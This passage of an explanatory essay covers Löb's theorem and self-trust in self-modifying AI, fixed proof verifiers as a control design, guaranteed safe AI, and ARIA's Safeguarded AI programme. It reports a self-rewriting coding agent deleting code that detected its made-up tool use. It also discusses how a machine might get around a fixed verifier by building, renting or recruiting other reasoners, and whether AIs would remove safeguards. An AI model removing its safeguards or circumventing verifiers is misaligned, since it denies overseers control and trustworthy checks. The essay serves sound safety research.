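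A finite supply of trust need not limit the number of steps in practice. Yudkowsky imagined about a billion rewrites, and a machine that starts at level one billion has enough levels for them. But a machine also relies on its later reasoning when it doesn't rewrite itself. For example, a machine that decides to think for another minute before acting is trusting the proofs it will find in that minute. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that building a successor with one's goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same over time. If every decision to rely on later reasoning used up a level, and the machine made one each second, a billion levels would last about 32 years, though the builders could start with 10^100. The more serious oddity is that each successor can prove less than its parent, even though a self-improving machine is supposed to become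 more capable.

### What each step down loses

Goodstein sequences illustrate the loss. The number 4 can be written using only 2s, as 2². Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. Next the 4s become 5s, and so on. At each step, any exponent larger than the current base is also written in powers of that base. The sequence continues with 60, 83 and 109, and keeps growing for an extremely long time. It eventually falls to 0, but the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

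Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. Peano arithmetic proves this for any particular starting number, such as 4, but it does not prove the general statement. It also proves that each starting number has its own proof in Peano arithmetic. If T is Peano arithmetic, T+1 has the extra axioms needed to infer "the sequence reaches 0 from every number" from "T has a proof for every number", so T+1 proves Goodstein's theorem.

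Now suppose that an action is safe only if a certain program always finishes, and that the program runs a Goodstein sequence from whatever number it receives. A parent that reasons in T+1 can prove the action safe, but its successor, which reasons in T, cannot, so it has to refuse an action that its parent would have taken. This loss begins with the first step down. Few practical programs depend on Goodstein sequences, so the example does not show how often such a loss would matter.

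### Can any chain of trust be endless?

The argument from ordinals covers only chains that descend through T+3, T+2 and so on. Logicians have also asked whether there can be any endless chain of theories in which each one proves the next one reliable. The answer depends on the kind of statement for which each theory proves the next reliable.

In a model of a thermostat where a computer can calculate the temperature at each moment, one observation can confirm the claim "The room reaches 73 at some time." As Walsh reports, a program can generate an endless chain of theories, each proving that the next is right about all claims of this form. No finite number of observations can confirm the claim "From some time on, the room stays below 74." No program can generate an endless chain of theories that are all right about claims of this second form, with each proving that the next one is. Programs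 produce the successors of a self-improving AI, so this result is directly relevant to them, at least in a closed and predictable environment.

For a still wider class of statements, which can refer to all infinite sets of numbers, *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proved that no endless chain exists, whether or not a program could generate it. The short proof in *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) adds to a basic theory the claim that such a chain exists, and shows that the resulting theory would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, that theory is contradictory, so there is no such chain.

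Endless chains of theories do exist if each theory has to prove only that the next is consistent. But logicians have to construct these theories artificially, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove, for any such chain, that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. Any way around the obstacle therefore requires a weaker kind of trust or an unusual kind of theory.

### A puzzle about self-trust

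These results do not mean that logic prevents anyone from building AI. When Yudkowsky announced the tiling paper, he wrote that its content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The model uses first-order logic, a formal language that suits a computer chip but represents most of the world poorly. An agent in the model can also trust proofs partly because a valid proof stays valid whatever the agent learns later. Probabilities can fall with new evidence, and the paper left open how an agent that reasons with them could trust its successors. Fallenstein and Soares likewise thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but studied proofs because they were the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

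Yudkowsky defended the work by comparing it to chess. He argued that knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, but that people who don't know even that much are confused about the game. He thought people who can't explain how an idealised agent could coherently trust its own future reasoning are similarly far from building a stable self-modifying AI.

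A reader objected that this was one of perhaps ten billion equally plausible models of self-improvement. The reader said one could just as well model such an AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere, and that a formal model lets people state exactly what it fails to do.

The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2013. Today's self-rewriting coding agents keep a change because it passed a test, so Löb's theorem does not block them. The theorem applies to a machine that builds a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is sound. Yudkowsky once thought this kind of machine was necessary for survival, but it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself unless its designers find some other basis for trust.

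## What ways around this obstacle have been found?

A parent cannot prove that an equally strong successor's proofs are true, but its designers could ask it to prove something weaker. The weaker condition must be provable and still rule out dangerous successors, and designers can easily choose one that fails one of these requirements.

In the example with two registers, suppose the designers call a pair of numbers acceptable if it is right, or if T proves that it is acceptable:

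OK(x, y) ↔ Safe(x, y) ∨ □OK(x, y)

A1 can now approve A0, because any pair that T proves acceptable is acceptable by definition. But an acceptable pair may still be wrong, because a string of proofs about proofs need not end at a pair that satisfies Safe. The definition lets T prove □OK(x, y) → OK(x, y), and by Löb's theorem T then proves OK(x, y) for every x and y. Henkin's sentence is provable for the same reason. The condition therefore approves every action, and A0 would be free to write 1 and 1 and lose $1,000.

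### An endless chain of theories

Another idea is to give each generation its own theory. T₀ consists of T and, for every statement φ, an axiom that φ is true if T₁ proves it. T₁ has the same axioms about T₂, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₀ could approve a successor that reasons in T₁, and each successor could approve the next in the same way, without end.

The chain fails even though none of these theories has an axiom about its own proofs. T₀ can prove that raising every index by 1 turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. So if T₀ proved a contradiction, T₁ would prove one too, and by T₀'s axiom that contradiction would be true. Since a contradiction can't be true, T₀ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

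Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper describes a repair. Let T be Peano arithmetic, and let ψ(n) stand for "the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF". ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a much stronger theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of their work. The axioms of Tₙ now have a guard:

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

For any particular n, a computer can decode n and confirm that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Each theory can therefore remove its own guard and infer φ from a proof in the next theory. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. Raising all the indices also raises the numbers in the guards, so the argument against the first chain no longer works.

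The repaired chain is consistent. If T₀ proved a contradiction, the proof would have to use a false instance of a guarded axiom, since the axioms of T are true. In that instance, ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves a false statement. The proof in T₁ must also use a false instance, so ψ(1) is true, and the same argument applies to every later n. An inconsistency in T₀ would therefore imply that ZF is consistent. A theory slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic can prove this implication. If T₀ were inconsistent, that theory could also prove the inconsistency, and hence that ZF is consistent. But it is too weak to prove that ZF is consistent, so T₀ contains no contradiction.

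The drawback is that T₀ proves a false theorem. T₀ can prove that if ψ(n) held for every n, the old argument would produce a contradiction. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, so an agent that reasons in T₀ can prove that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose someone connects a cooling unit to a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and starts the unit when it finds one. The agent can prove that the unit will eventually start, but the unit will never start if ZF is consistent, as mathematicians believe.

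The theories in this chain are consistent but not sound, so the chain does not conflict with the results that rule out endless chains of theories that are right about certain kinds of claims. Every generation keeps at least the full strength of T, which is impossible in a descending chain, but an agent that proves falsehoods about which programs finish is poorly suited to safeguarding goals.

### One theory with an unknown number

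The tiling paper's other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for all generations. The designers add a symbol *k* to the language of T. It stands for some whole number, and the theory has no information about which one. The new axioms, one for each statement φ, are:

k > 0 → (□φ → φ with k − 1 in place of k)

Here □ means provability in the extended theory itself. If *k* is positive and the theory proves "the room stays at or below 74 for the next *k* steps", then the room stays at or below 74 for the next *k* − 1 steps.

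Induction on *k* shows that these axioms are consistent. If *k* is 0, the condition k > 0 is false, so the new axioms are automatically true. If all the axioms are true when *k* is some number *n*, then so is every theorem, because valid proofs preserve truth. When *k* is *n* + 1, the new axioms require any provable φ to be true with *n* in place of *k*, and it is, because φ is a theorem. All the axioms and theorems are therefore true for every value of *k*.

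The theory does not satisfy the assumption of Löb's theorem. It proves that if *k* is positive, then the theory is consistent, but it cannot prove that *k* is positive, since its axioms are also true when *k* is 0.

Suppose that each agent in a line acts only on a proof that the room will stay at or below 74 for the next *k* steps. A parent is considering a successor that will take over after one step. If *k* is 0, there is nothing to prove. If *k* is positive, the parent knows that the successor will act only on a proof covering *k* steps, and the axiom lets the parent infer safety for *k* − 1 steps after the takeover. If the parent also proves that its own step is safe, it has proved safety for all *k* steps. The parent can therefore approve a successor that reasons in exactly the same theory, and that successor can approve the next one in the same way.

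We can see from outside that the theorem holds for every value of *k*, so the room stays safe for any number of steps. The agent cannot see this, and by this route it cannot even prove that the room is safe for the next ten steps, because it cannot rule out that *k* is 0. It is also unclear what *k* would represent to a real agent, or what it would mean for the agent to believe axioms about *k*. The method also needs a goal that divides into steps, such as "the room never passes 74". It does not work for "the room reaches 73 at some time", since each generation could leave the work to the next. Still, both constructions show that agents can sometimes approve equally strong successors despite Löb's theorem.

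### An implementation in a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) later turned a version of this idea into working software. They used HOL4, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs) based on higher-order logic (HOL). Kumar and others had already described HOL inside HOL4, so there was an inner copy of the logic to reason about and an outer copy to reason in.

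Fallenstein and Kumar wanted the outer logic to prove statements of the form "if the inner logic proves φ, then φ". Gödel's theorem means that this needs an extra assumption, so they assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining a smaller number of smaller sets. A collection this large contains a model of HOL, a set of objects that satisfies all of HOL's axioms. An earlier theorem showed that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every such model. To complete the argument, the new software proved that φ means the same thing in this model as it does outside it.

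A proof in the inner logic cannot assume the cardinal. If the outer logic assumes two cardinals, one larger than the other, it can rely on inner proofs that assume one, and if it assumes *n* + 1, it can rely on inner proofs that assume *n*. The number of cardinals drops by one at each step, as the level does in the countdown through T+2, T+1 and T.

To avoid fixing the starting level, Fallenstein and Kumar used a variable. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version, including a new replacement mechanism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. Let L(t) mean that *t* nested inaccessible cardinals exist. The software proves, for every version *v*:

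If HOL proves ∀t ( L(t) → Safe(t, v) ), then ∀t ( L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) ).

Relying on the proof uses up one cardinal. Installing *v* also uses up one update, so a system that must be safe for *t* + 1 updates needs *v* to be safe for only *t*. Because both numbers fall by one, the next version can use the same principle to approve its own successor.

The remaining assumption is that L(t + 1) holds for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity that set theorists often assume. A file on a disk does not depend on whether such infinities exist, so the guarantee needs only that assuming them never leads HOL to a false conclusion about a program. Most set theorists would expect this, but HOL cannot prove it.

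The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, explains that researchers relying on theory alone might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. The most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one symbol apply to many types of object. The software has to give each use of such a symbol its own meaning in the model and keep the types apart.

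A machine could apply this principle by splitting the work between two parts. The suggester can be any powerful program, even one that is poorly understood. It proposes an action or a new version of the software, together with a proof of safety. A small, fixed verifier checks the proof and blocks the proposal if the proof fails. The suggester does not have to be trustworthy, because a harmful proposal gets through only if it comes with a proof that the verifier accepts.

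Fallenstein and Kumar built the logical tools that such a verifier would need to approve new reasoners, but left a self-modifying, self-verifying system to future work. MIRI said their next goal was to build toy agents that reason this way inside HOL, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's 2013 paper changes the logic and avoids large cardinals. It adds a predicate A to Peano arithmetic, where A(φ) means that φ is assertible, roughly that a rational reasoner has good grounds to affirm it. The system has the rule φ → A(φ), because anything it establishes is assertible, but it lacks the reverse rule that whatever is assertible is true. If the system's theorems about arithmetic are true, it can affirm that everything it proves is assertible, which is a way of verifying its own soundness.

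The predicate gives rise to a variant of the liar paradox. Let S be the sentence "S is not assertible". If S were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts S, so the system proves that S is false. In ordinary logic it would follow that S is assertible. The negation of S is also assertible, because the system has proved it, so a contradiction would be assertible. Weaver avoids this by using intuitionistic logic for assertibility, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. His system proves only that if S were assertible, a contradiction would be too.

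In the register example, A1 can now prove that any numbers A0 writes are *assertibly* right, but it still cannot prove that they are right. Weaver's agents can still act, because they are allowed to act on assertible conclusions. However, the designers have taken the final step from "assertible" to "true" for them. The designers may be entitled to take that step, but the agents have no argument for it.

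### Trust in degrees

Löb's theorem concerns statements that a theory proves outright. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. A machine that is only 99.99% sure of its successor's reasoning may therefore escape the obstacle, but it must then describe its own probabilities without contradiction.

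Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that this is possible, if the machine never knows its own probabilities exactly. Let P(φ) be the probability it assigns to φ. For all fractions *a* and *b*, they require:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P(φ) < b ) = 1

If the probability the machine assigns to a sentence falls strictly inside a range, the machine is certain that it does. Let G be the sentence "the machine assigns G a probability below 1", and let P(G) be the probability the machine assigns to it. If P(G) were below 1, the machine would be certain of that, which is what G states, so P(G) would be 1. This is a contradiction, so P(G) must be 1. The machine is therefore certain that P(G) is below 1, which is false, but it is also certain that P(G) is above every number short of 1, such as 0.999999. Its error about P(G) is smaller than any positive fraction,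 and allowing that error avoids the paradox.

The proof shows that such probabilities exist, but Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible. The tiling paper also discussed the result but did not explain how an agent would use such probabilities to decide whether to build a successor.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them daily as it finds more proofs. It treats each probability as a market price between 0 and 1. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. If the market kept pricing each statement "the *n*th decimal digit of π is 7" at 0.5, although only about one in ten is true, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling at that price every day. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader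 with limited losses can do this, so the price must settle near 0.1 unless the market finds a faster way to calculate the digits.

The same pressure gradually leads the machine to trust itself. In the long run, its present price for a statement, conditional on its future self pricing that statement above 0.9, is at least about 0.9, because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference. The machine also learns that its theory has no short proof of a contradiction. The price on day *n* of "there is no such proof with fewer than 2ⁿ symbols" approaches 1 as the days pass. But the price of "the theory is consistent", which covers proofs of any length, settles strictly below 1. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of this statement within the theory.

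All these guarantees concern the long run, and none gives a date by which the prices are reliable. Demski and colleagues point out that the early prices can be almost anything. This is a serious weakness for a machine whose first rewrite may be the most important. In an early tiling result, an agent built on logical induction comes to prefer its own future choices to those of a rival program, but only for a fixed number of steps, and only if it can work out in advance everything the rival would do. The second condition excludes the smarter successors for which the agent most needs a theory of trust. Extending the result to longer periods is hard because each extra step depends on another approximate equality. If new equalities arrive faster than the old ones become accurate, the agent never has grounds to trust itself over the whole period.

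### An agent with no reason to change itself

Demski, a former MIRI researcher, has lost interest in logical proofs that every action is safe. He thinks results about expected value can be strong enough with less suspicious assumptions. MIRI argued in 2015 that the usual theory of expected utility does not respect the Vingean principle, because it assumes an agent can calculate the consequences of all its possible actions. Demski and colleagues try to prove tiling for agents that maximise expected utility without knowing exactly what they will choose later.

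Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which the programmer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Paying looks like a pure loss once the coin has landed heads, but an updateless agent still pays, because before the toss a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. It therefore has no reason to rewrite itself before the toss, unlike an agent that would refuse to pay on heads.

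In the version called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately:

response to o = the action a that maximises E( u | I respond to o with a )

Here *u* is utility, and the agent calculates the expected value E from its original probabilities, without updating them on *o*. The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* is that, under five assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to taking its best action that involves no self-modification.

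Consider a robot that could use a soldering iron today to force itself to open a window tomorrow. The proof compares this with a series of alternatives:

1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then opening the window tomorrow anyway. This is the *fairness* assumption: the world rewards what the robot does, not how its circuits lead it to do it.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions for today and tomorrow. To keep the comparison to pairs, the theorem assumes *limited self-modification*, meaning that each modification changes the response to only one other observation and cannot force further modifications.
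3. The best pair is worth no more than acting well today and leaving tomorrow's action to whatever calculation picks out the best pair. The paper calls this assumption *faith in joint argmax*.
4. That calculation picks the same action for tomorrow as the robot's ordinary rule, which considers tomorrow's response separately. This is *action coordination*.
5. The robot is certain that it will follow its ordinary rule, though not of what the rule will recommend. This is *knowledge of the decision procedure*.

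Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best action that doesn't involve it. The theorem does not exclude ties, so an indifferent robot might still solder. It also preserves only the way the agent makes decisions, whatever its goals are.

An example from the same paper shows why coordination matters. An agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that expects to press red on one occasion will press red on the other, so it can end up with $5. If it could press green the first time and rewire itself to press green the second time, it would get $5 more. The theorem applies only to problems where such coordination failures don't occur.

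Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and single out one assumption, faith in joint argmax, as a weakness. It requires the agent either to estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, or to overestimate that value. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. In practice the assumption amounts to logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of what one already knows, though their paper does not list omniscience among its assumptions.

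A more recent manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, uses that name for the problem and tries to remove it. The manuscript first allows the agent to misjudge the value of its future choice by up to ε, and shows that self-modification can then look better than the alternatives by at most ε. The error passes through the proof without growing. It then considers an agent that learns from repeated decisions, and shows that under further conditions the errors ε₁, ε₂, … shrink on average:

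(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) / T → 0 as T grows

An average error can approach zero while large errors continue. If the error were 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 in all others, the average over a billion rounds would be only about 0.00003. The agent would still have had a strong but mistaken reason to modify itself in more than 31,000 rounds, and a single irreversible modification could do permanent damage. The result therefore suits an agent that can undo its mistakes better than one that modifies itself irreversibly.

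The manuscript's main version also assumes that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in another. An agent can do without this assumption if it settles for the best option within a restricted class. Otherwise it has to keep exploring, trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often but less and less frequently. It can learn the value of a modification by acting as if the modification had been made, so it does not need to make any irreversible rewrite. But some ordinary actions may be disastrous, and an agent that controls something dangerous cannot try them all. Every version is still restricted to modifications that change a single response, and the manuscript leaves open what happens when a successor learns with its own separate system of probabilities.

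### What if the machine can never rewrite its verifier?

Each of these constructions lets a machine change the part of itself that approves changes. A simpler design forbids such changes. In the operating-system example, Fallenstein and Kumar describe a replacement mechanism that requires a proof that the new version protects the file until the next replacement. It also compares the code to confirm that the new version's replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged. People have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions. They can do this in a stronger theory, as T+1 can for T. The machine never has to prove that its own logic is sound, and it can install any number of updates.

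Some computer scientists who work on program verification concluded that the Löbian obstacle hardly matters. A machine chooses its own successors, so it can choose ones that are easy to check. If it replaces a slow sorting routine with a fast one, it has to prove only that both routines always return the same list, which doesn't require trusting any future proofs. For harder cases, it can group the states of the world into finitely many classes, assume that any transition between classes it can't rule out is possible, and check that no sequence of transitions reaches a forbidden class. In their view, MIRI had shown that one naive strategy fails and was developing a branch of logic to make that strategy work, when existing methods already avoided the problem.

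MIRI's researchers replied that people who make this defence rely on the reasoning they dismiss. People install a fixed verifier because they believe that a version with a proof of safety is safe. They may reason this way about the first machine, but that machine must reason the same way about its successors, since it cannot check the design of its millionth descendant in detail.

This reply is weak if every descendant carries the same verifier, since the verifier will check each new design when it arrives. It is stronger for machines that the AI builds through its ordinary actions. If the operating system sets up a second computer that searches for proofs and acts on them, the rule about updates does not apply. The system would then have to prove that the second computer's actions will be safe, which brings back the obstacle. The designers could allow it to build any machine with an exact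 copy of the verifier, but they would have to define, in the world model, what counts as building a machine that reasons, and whether that includes renting one or persuading a person to build one.

A fixed verifier also fixes the logic, so the machine can never adopt stronger axioms. This limitation seems minor, because a logic such as HOL is already strong enough for most of the mathematics that engineers use. The verifier's code can still change. Fallenstein and Kumar describe Milawa, a proof checker that users can replace entirely if they prove that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could have proved. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because users compare the two checkers without having to prove that either is right. A machine built this way could make its verifier faster, though not more powerful.

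Demski gives a different reason to care about tiling. If an AI would remove its safeguards given the chance, its builders are effectively working against it and must make sure it never gets that chance. Demski and colleagues therefore want to know whether a design would choose to keep its safeguards, even where people think they have ruled out self-modification. The concern is plausible, because one of the self-rewriting coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested deleted the code that detected its made-up tool use. But a theorem about idealised agents with a single modifiable response offers little protection yet, whereas engineers already know how to build a verifier and put it out of reach of ordinary software.

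The fixed verifier is the better solution for a machine that changes only through updates that pass a single check, but everything then depends on that check. Nobody can count on the machine to notice or repair an error in a part it isn't allowed to change, and people have found such errors even in the kernels of proof assistants, the small cores that decide whether to accept a proof.

A verifier of either kind also needs an exact definition of "safe". For the operating system, it can simply mean that nothing overwrites a certain file. In *Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence*, Kumar (2017) thought that proofs about AI systems were still premature because the specifications were unclear. Kumar named reasoning about more powerful agents as the one area where formal methods could already help.

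## Can "friendly" be written as a statement to be proved?

To prove that a program never overwrites a certain file, engineers have to define only the file and what counts as overwriting it. To prove that an AI is friendly, they need a definition of good outcomes and a world model that links the machine's outputs to those outcomes. They also have to set a limit on the chance of harm, because no model predicts the world with certainty. A schematic version of the statement is:

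for every w in W: P_w( H by time t, if the AI follows π ) < ε

Here π is the AI's policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything it has done and observed so far. W is a class of possible environments, H is a harmful event, and ε is the upper bound on the probability that H occurs by time t.

Even this falls short of friendliness, because a machine that never does anything may satisfy it without benefiting anyone. A statement about benefits would need a measure of how good each outcome is. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude measures with no upper limit because they want a specification that a machine can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising.

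### What each symbol leaves open

Suppose an AI runs the heating in a block of flats, and the residents ask for a proof that it won't harm them.

A provable statement that an AI is friendly has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition based on causes, which they call just a starting point. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and every situation has a default utility, which is what people can normally expect in it. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better one. Suppose a warm flat has a utility of 0.9 and a chilly one 0.6, and the AI lets a flat get chilly to save fuel. The AI has harmed the resident if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. The definition doesn't determine the default, or whose utilities to use when one resident likes 65 degrees and another likes 75.

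Another option is to compare the AI with a machine that does nothing. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". In the block of flats, doing nothing means the boiler stays off and everybody freezes, so an AI that heated only half the flats would compare well.

The class W has to include every kind of winter, boiler and resident the building may face. If it omits record cold, the theorem doesn't apply when people most need protection. If it includes a winter when the gas supply stops, the statement is false for every possible AI. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the proof could cover everything a person might do, which avoids having to predict what they will do. But if a resident might leave the windows open all January,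 no AI can guarantee a warm flat. The builders then have to leave such behaviour out of W or decide that the resulting cold flat doesn't count as harm.

The probabilities depend on assumptions too. Suppose the building has two boilers, and each has at most a 3% chance of failing during the winter. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is at most 0.09%. If both boilers depend on the same gas pipe, that chance may be as high as 3%. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to contain a set of probability distributions, for cases where nobody knows which is right. The limit then has to hold for all of them, but somebody still has to decide which distributions to include.

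A short time limit *t* misses slow harms, such as mould that takes years to grow. A longer limit gives the model more time to be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ on any given day, a guarantee proved for *n* days holds in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. For δ = 1/10,000, that is 99.7% over a month but only about 69% over ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it has to be verified again or switch to a safe mode. This building would need a backup controller for its safe mode, because switching off the heating in January is not safe.

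An ε of one in a million per building per winter allows about ten harmful incidents every winter across ten million buildings. Mathematics can't settle whether that is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide such limits by collective deliberation.

For a self-improving AI, even π is unclear, because the builders have to decide whether it includes programs the AI starts on other computers. If π doesn't include them, the world model has to predict what those programs will do.

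### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework for such statements, called guaranteed safe AI. Its world model takes a state and an action, and returns one or more probability distributions over what happens next. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, such as the highest probability that the AI harms a resident this winter. The verifier calculates this number or proves a bound on it, and the AI passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

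Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. For world models, level 0 means the builders have no explicit model. Higher levels include simulators learned from data, then causal models audited by human experts, and at level 4, models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. At level 5 the builders need no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Engineers can write a good model of an aircraft controller by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to help model anything as complex as people or the world economy. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

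Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through increasingly systematic testing, to level 10, which produces proofs short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't yet covered.

The scale for specifications shows how far the proposal is from specifying friendliness. At level 3, people write limited safety properties by hand. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine what some of its words, such as "person", refer to. At level 7, the specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Only level 7 would fully express friendliness, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't describe a method that reaches it.

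They do explain why the obvious shortcuts are risky. One is to replace "harm" with something easier to measure. The number of complaints may be a good guide to how comfortable residents are, but it stops being one if an AI lowers it by making it hard to complain. Another is to infer what people want from their behaviour. Even unlimited data usually fits several explanations. For example, a resident who always leaves the thermostat at 70 may like that temperature, or may never have learned to change it.

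### From human flourishing to secure software

In practice, the proposal has narrowed to specific harms in chosen domains. David Dalrymple, its joint lead author, initially had a broader hope at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) expected that people would eventually build auditable models of "the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". Dalrymple also conceded there that formally verifying fully general AI might be impossible, and suggested using AI to find provably correct solutions to particular problems.

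The 2024 framework gives eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. It also lists easier targets, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. The specification for each of these can leave out most of what people want.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that the framework could work. It planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as examples. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through such gatekeepers.

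In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine-learning side of the system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies were advancing faster than expected and would probably supply many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous general-purpose AI might not become openly available. This undermined the original plan, since a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get the same abilities without it. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, also wrote in the revised thesis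 of May 2026 that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

The new projects aim to prove security properties of real software and hardware. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), divided the work into eight-week cycles. One team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the builders then review the results and choose their next target. ARIA wanted an independent team to attack each component because a specification may be incomplete, a list of threats may omit real attacks, and assumptions about the underlying system may fail. By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million.

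In August 2026, ARIA moved the whole research area, which it calls an opportunity space, into a broader one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The change was administrative. ARIA's notice about *Mathematics for Safe AI* states that the remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected. Safeguarded AI is still due to end in late 2027. *Opportunity spaces* explains that programmes in different areas kept arriving at the same technologies and problems, so ARIA reorganised its research into seven spaces. The changes of 2025 and early 2026 matter more for friendliness, because they replaced a plan to control what AI does in the world with a plan to secure the software it might attack.

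### Can proof reach the physical world?

Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols, so engineers must model a road or a virus before they can prove anything about it. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used PropCheck to verify that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If perfect software removed exactly that share, the failure rate would fall from 50% to 40%.

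The gap is wider for the dangers that people most want AI safety to address. One application in the 2024 framework is an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Dickson argued that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating it in a complete human body for years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which has two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A full-body simulation would also need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map one-millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

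Dickson accepted that AI would help people find proofs, but expected it to be a major help with the whole task only once it was superintelligent, if at all. This already looks too pessimistic for software, where ARIA is relying on existing AI to do most of the search for proofs. His view is more plausible for models of people and societies, because finding proofs faster doesn't settle which minds to model or what to count as misinformation. A chatbot's answer might mislead a voter in any country, and even an authentic photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

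A proof about a physical machine also has to describe the machine actually in use. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can't make a certain pathogen. The buyer can check the proof on a computer, but has to inspect the synthesiser to know that its circuits match the ones in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware it runs on. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open challenges.

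### Four levels and the gaps between them

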